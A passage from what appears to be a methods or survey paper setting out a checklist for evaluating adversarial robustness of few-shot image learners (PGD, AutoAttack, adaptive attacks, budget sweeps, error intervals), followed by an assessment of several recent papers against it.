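2. Run the same attack on an undefended copy of the learner. On photographs at 8/255, its accuracy should be close to zero. If it is not, the attack is too weak or contains a mistake.
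3. Run PGD with many steps and several starting points, then AutoAttack, and count only the images that survive everything. This catches perturbations that a single attack misses, including many cases of gradient masking.
4. Design an attack for the specific defence, and include the adaptation step if queries influence the classifier. This exposes defences that only obstruct standard attacks.
5. Plot robust accuracy for budgets from 0 to 0.5. The plot reveals leads that exist at only one budget, and attacks that fail the grey-image check.
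6. Report clean accuracy and chance level next to robust accuracy. Otherwise a nearly useless learner can appear robust because its gap is small.
7. Calculate intervals over tasks, compare learners on the same tasks, and repeat the training. This keeps random variation from passing as progress.

Recent papers meet parts of this list. *Learning What Not to Learn* uses both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack and gives results at 1/255 and 4/255. Jia and colleagues also use both attacks, but the two sets of scores contradict each other. Kumano's attacks pass the second check, since they push models with standard training below chance, but they do not act on pixels, so their budgets are not comparable with the usual ones. The study of few-shot anomaly detection includes an adaptive attack, and its undefended detectors also fall below chance.

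*ANROT-HELANet* reports clean accuracy and error bars, but it fails the second check and uses only a one-step attack. The 2022 paper by Subramanya and Pirsiavash passes more of the checks, with intervals over 1,000 tasks, a PGD attack of up to 200 steps, and budgets large enough to reduce accuracy to zero. It also gives a verified lower bound for one model.
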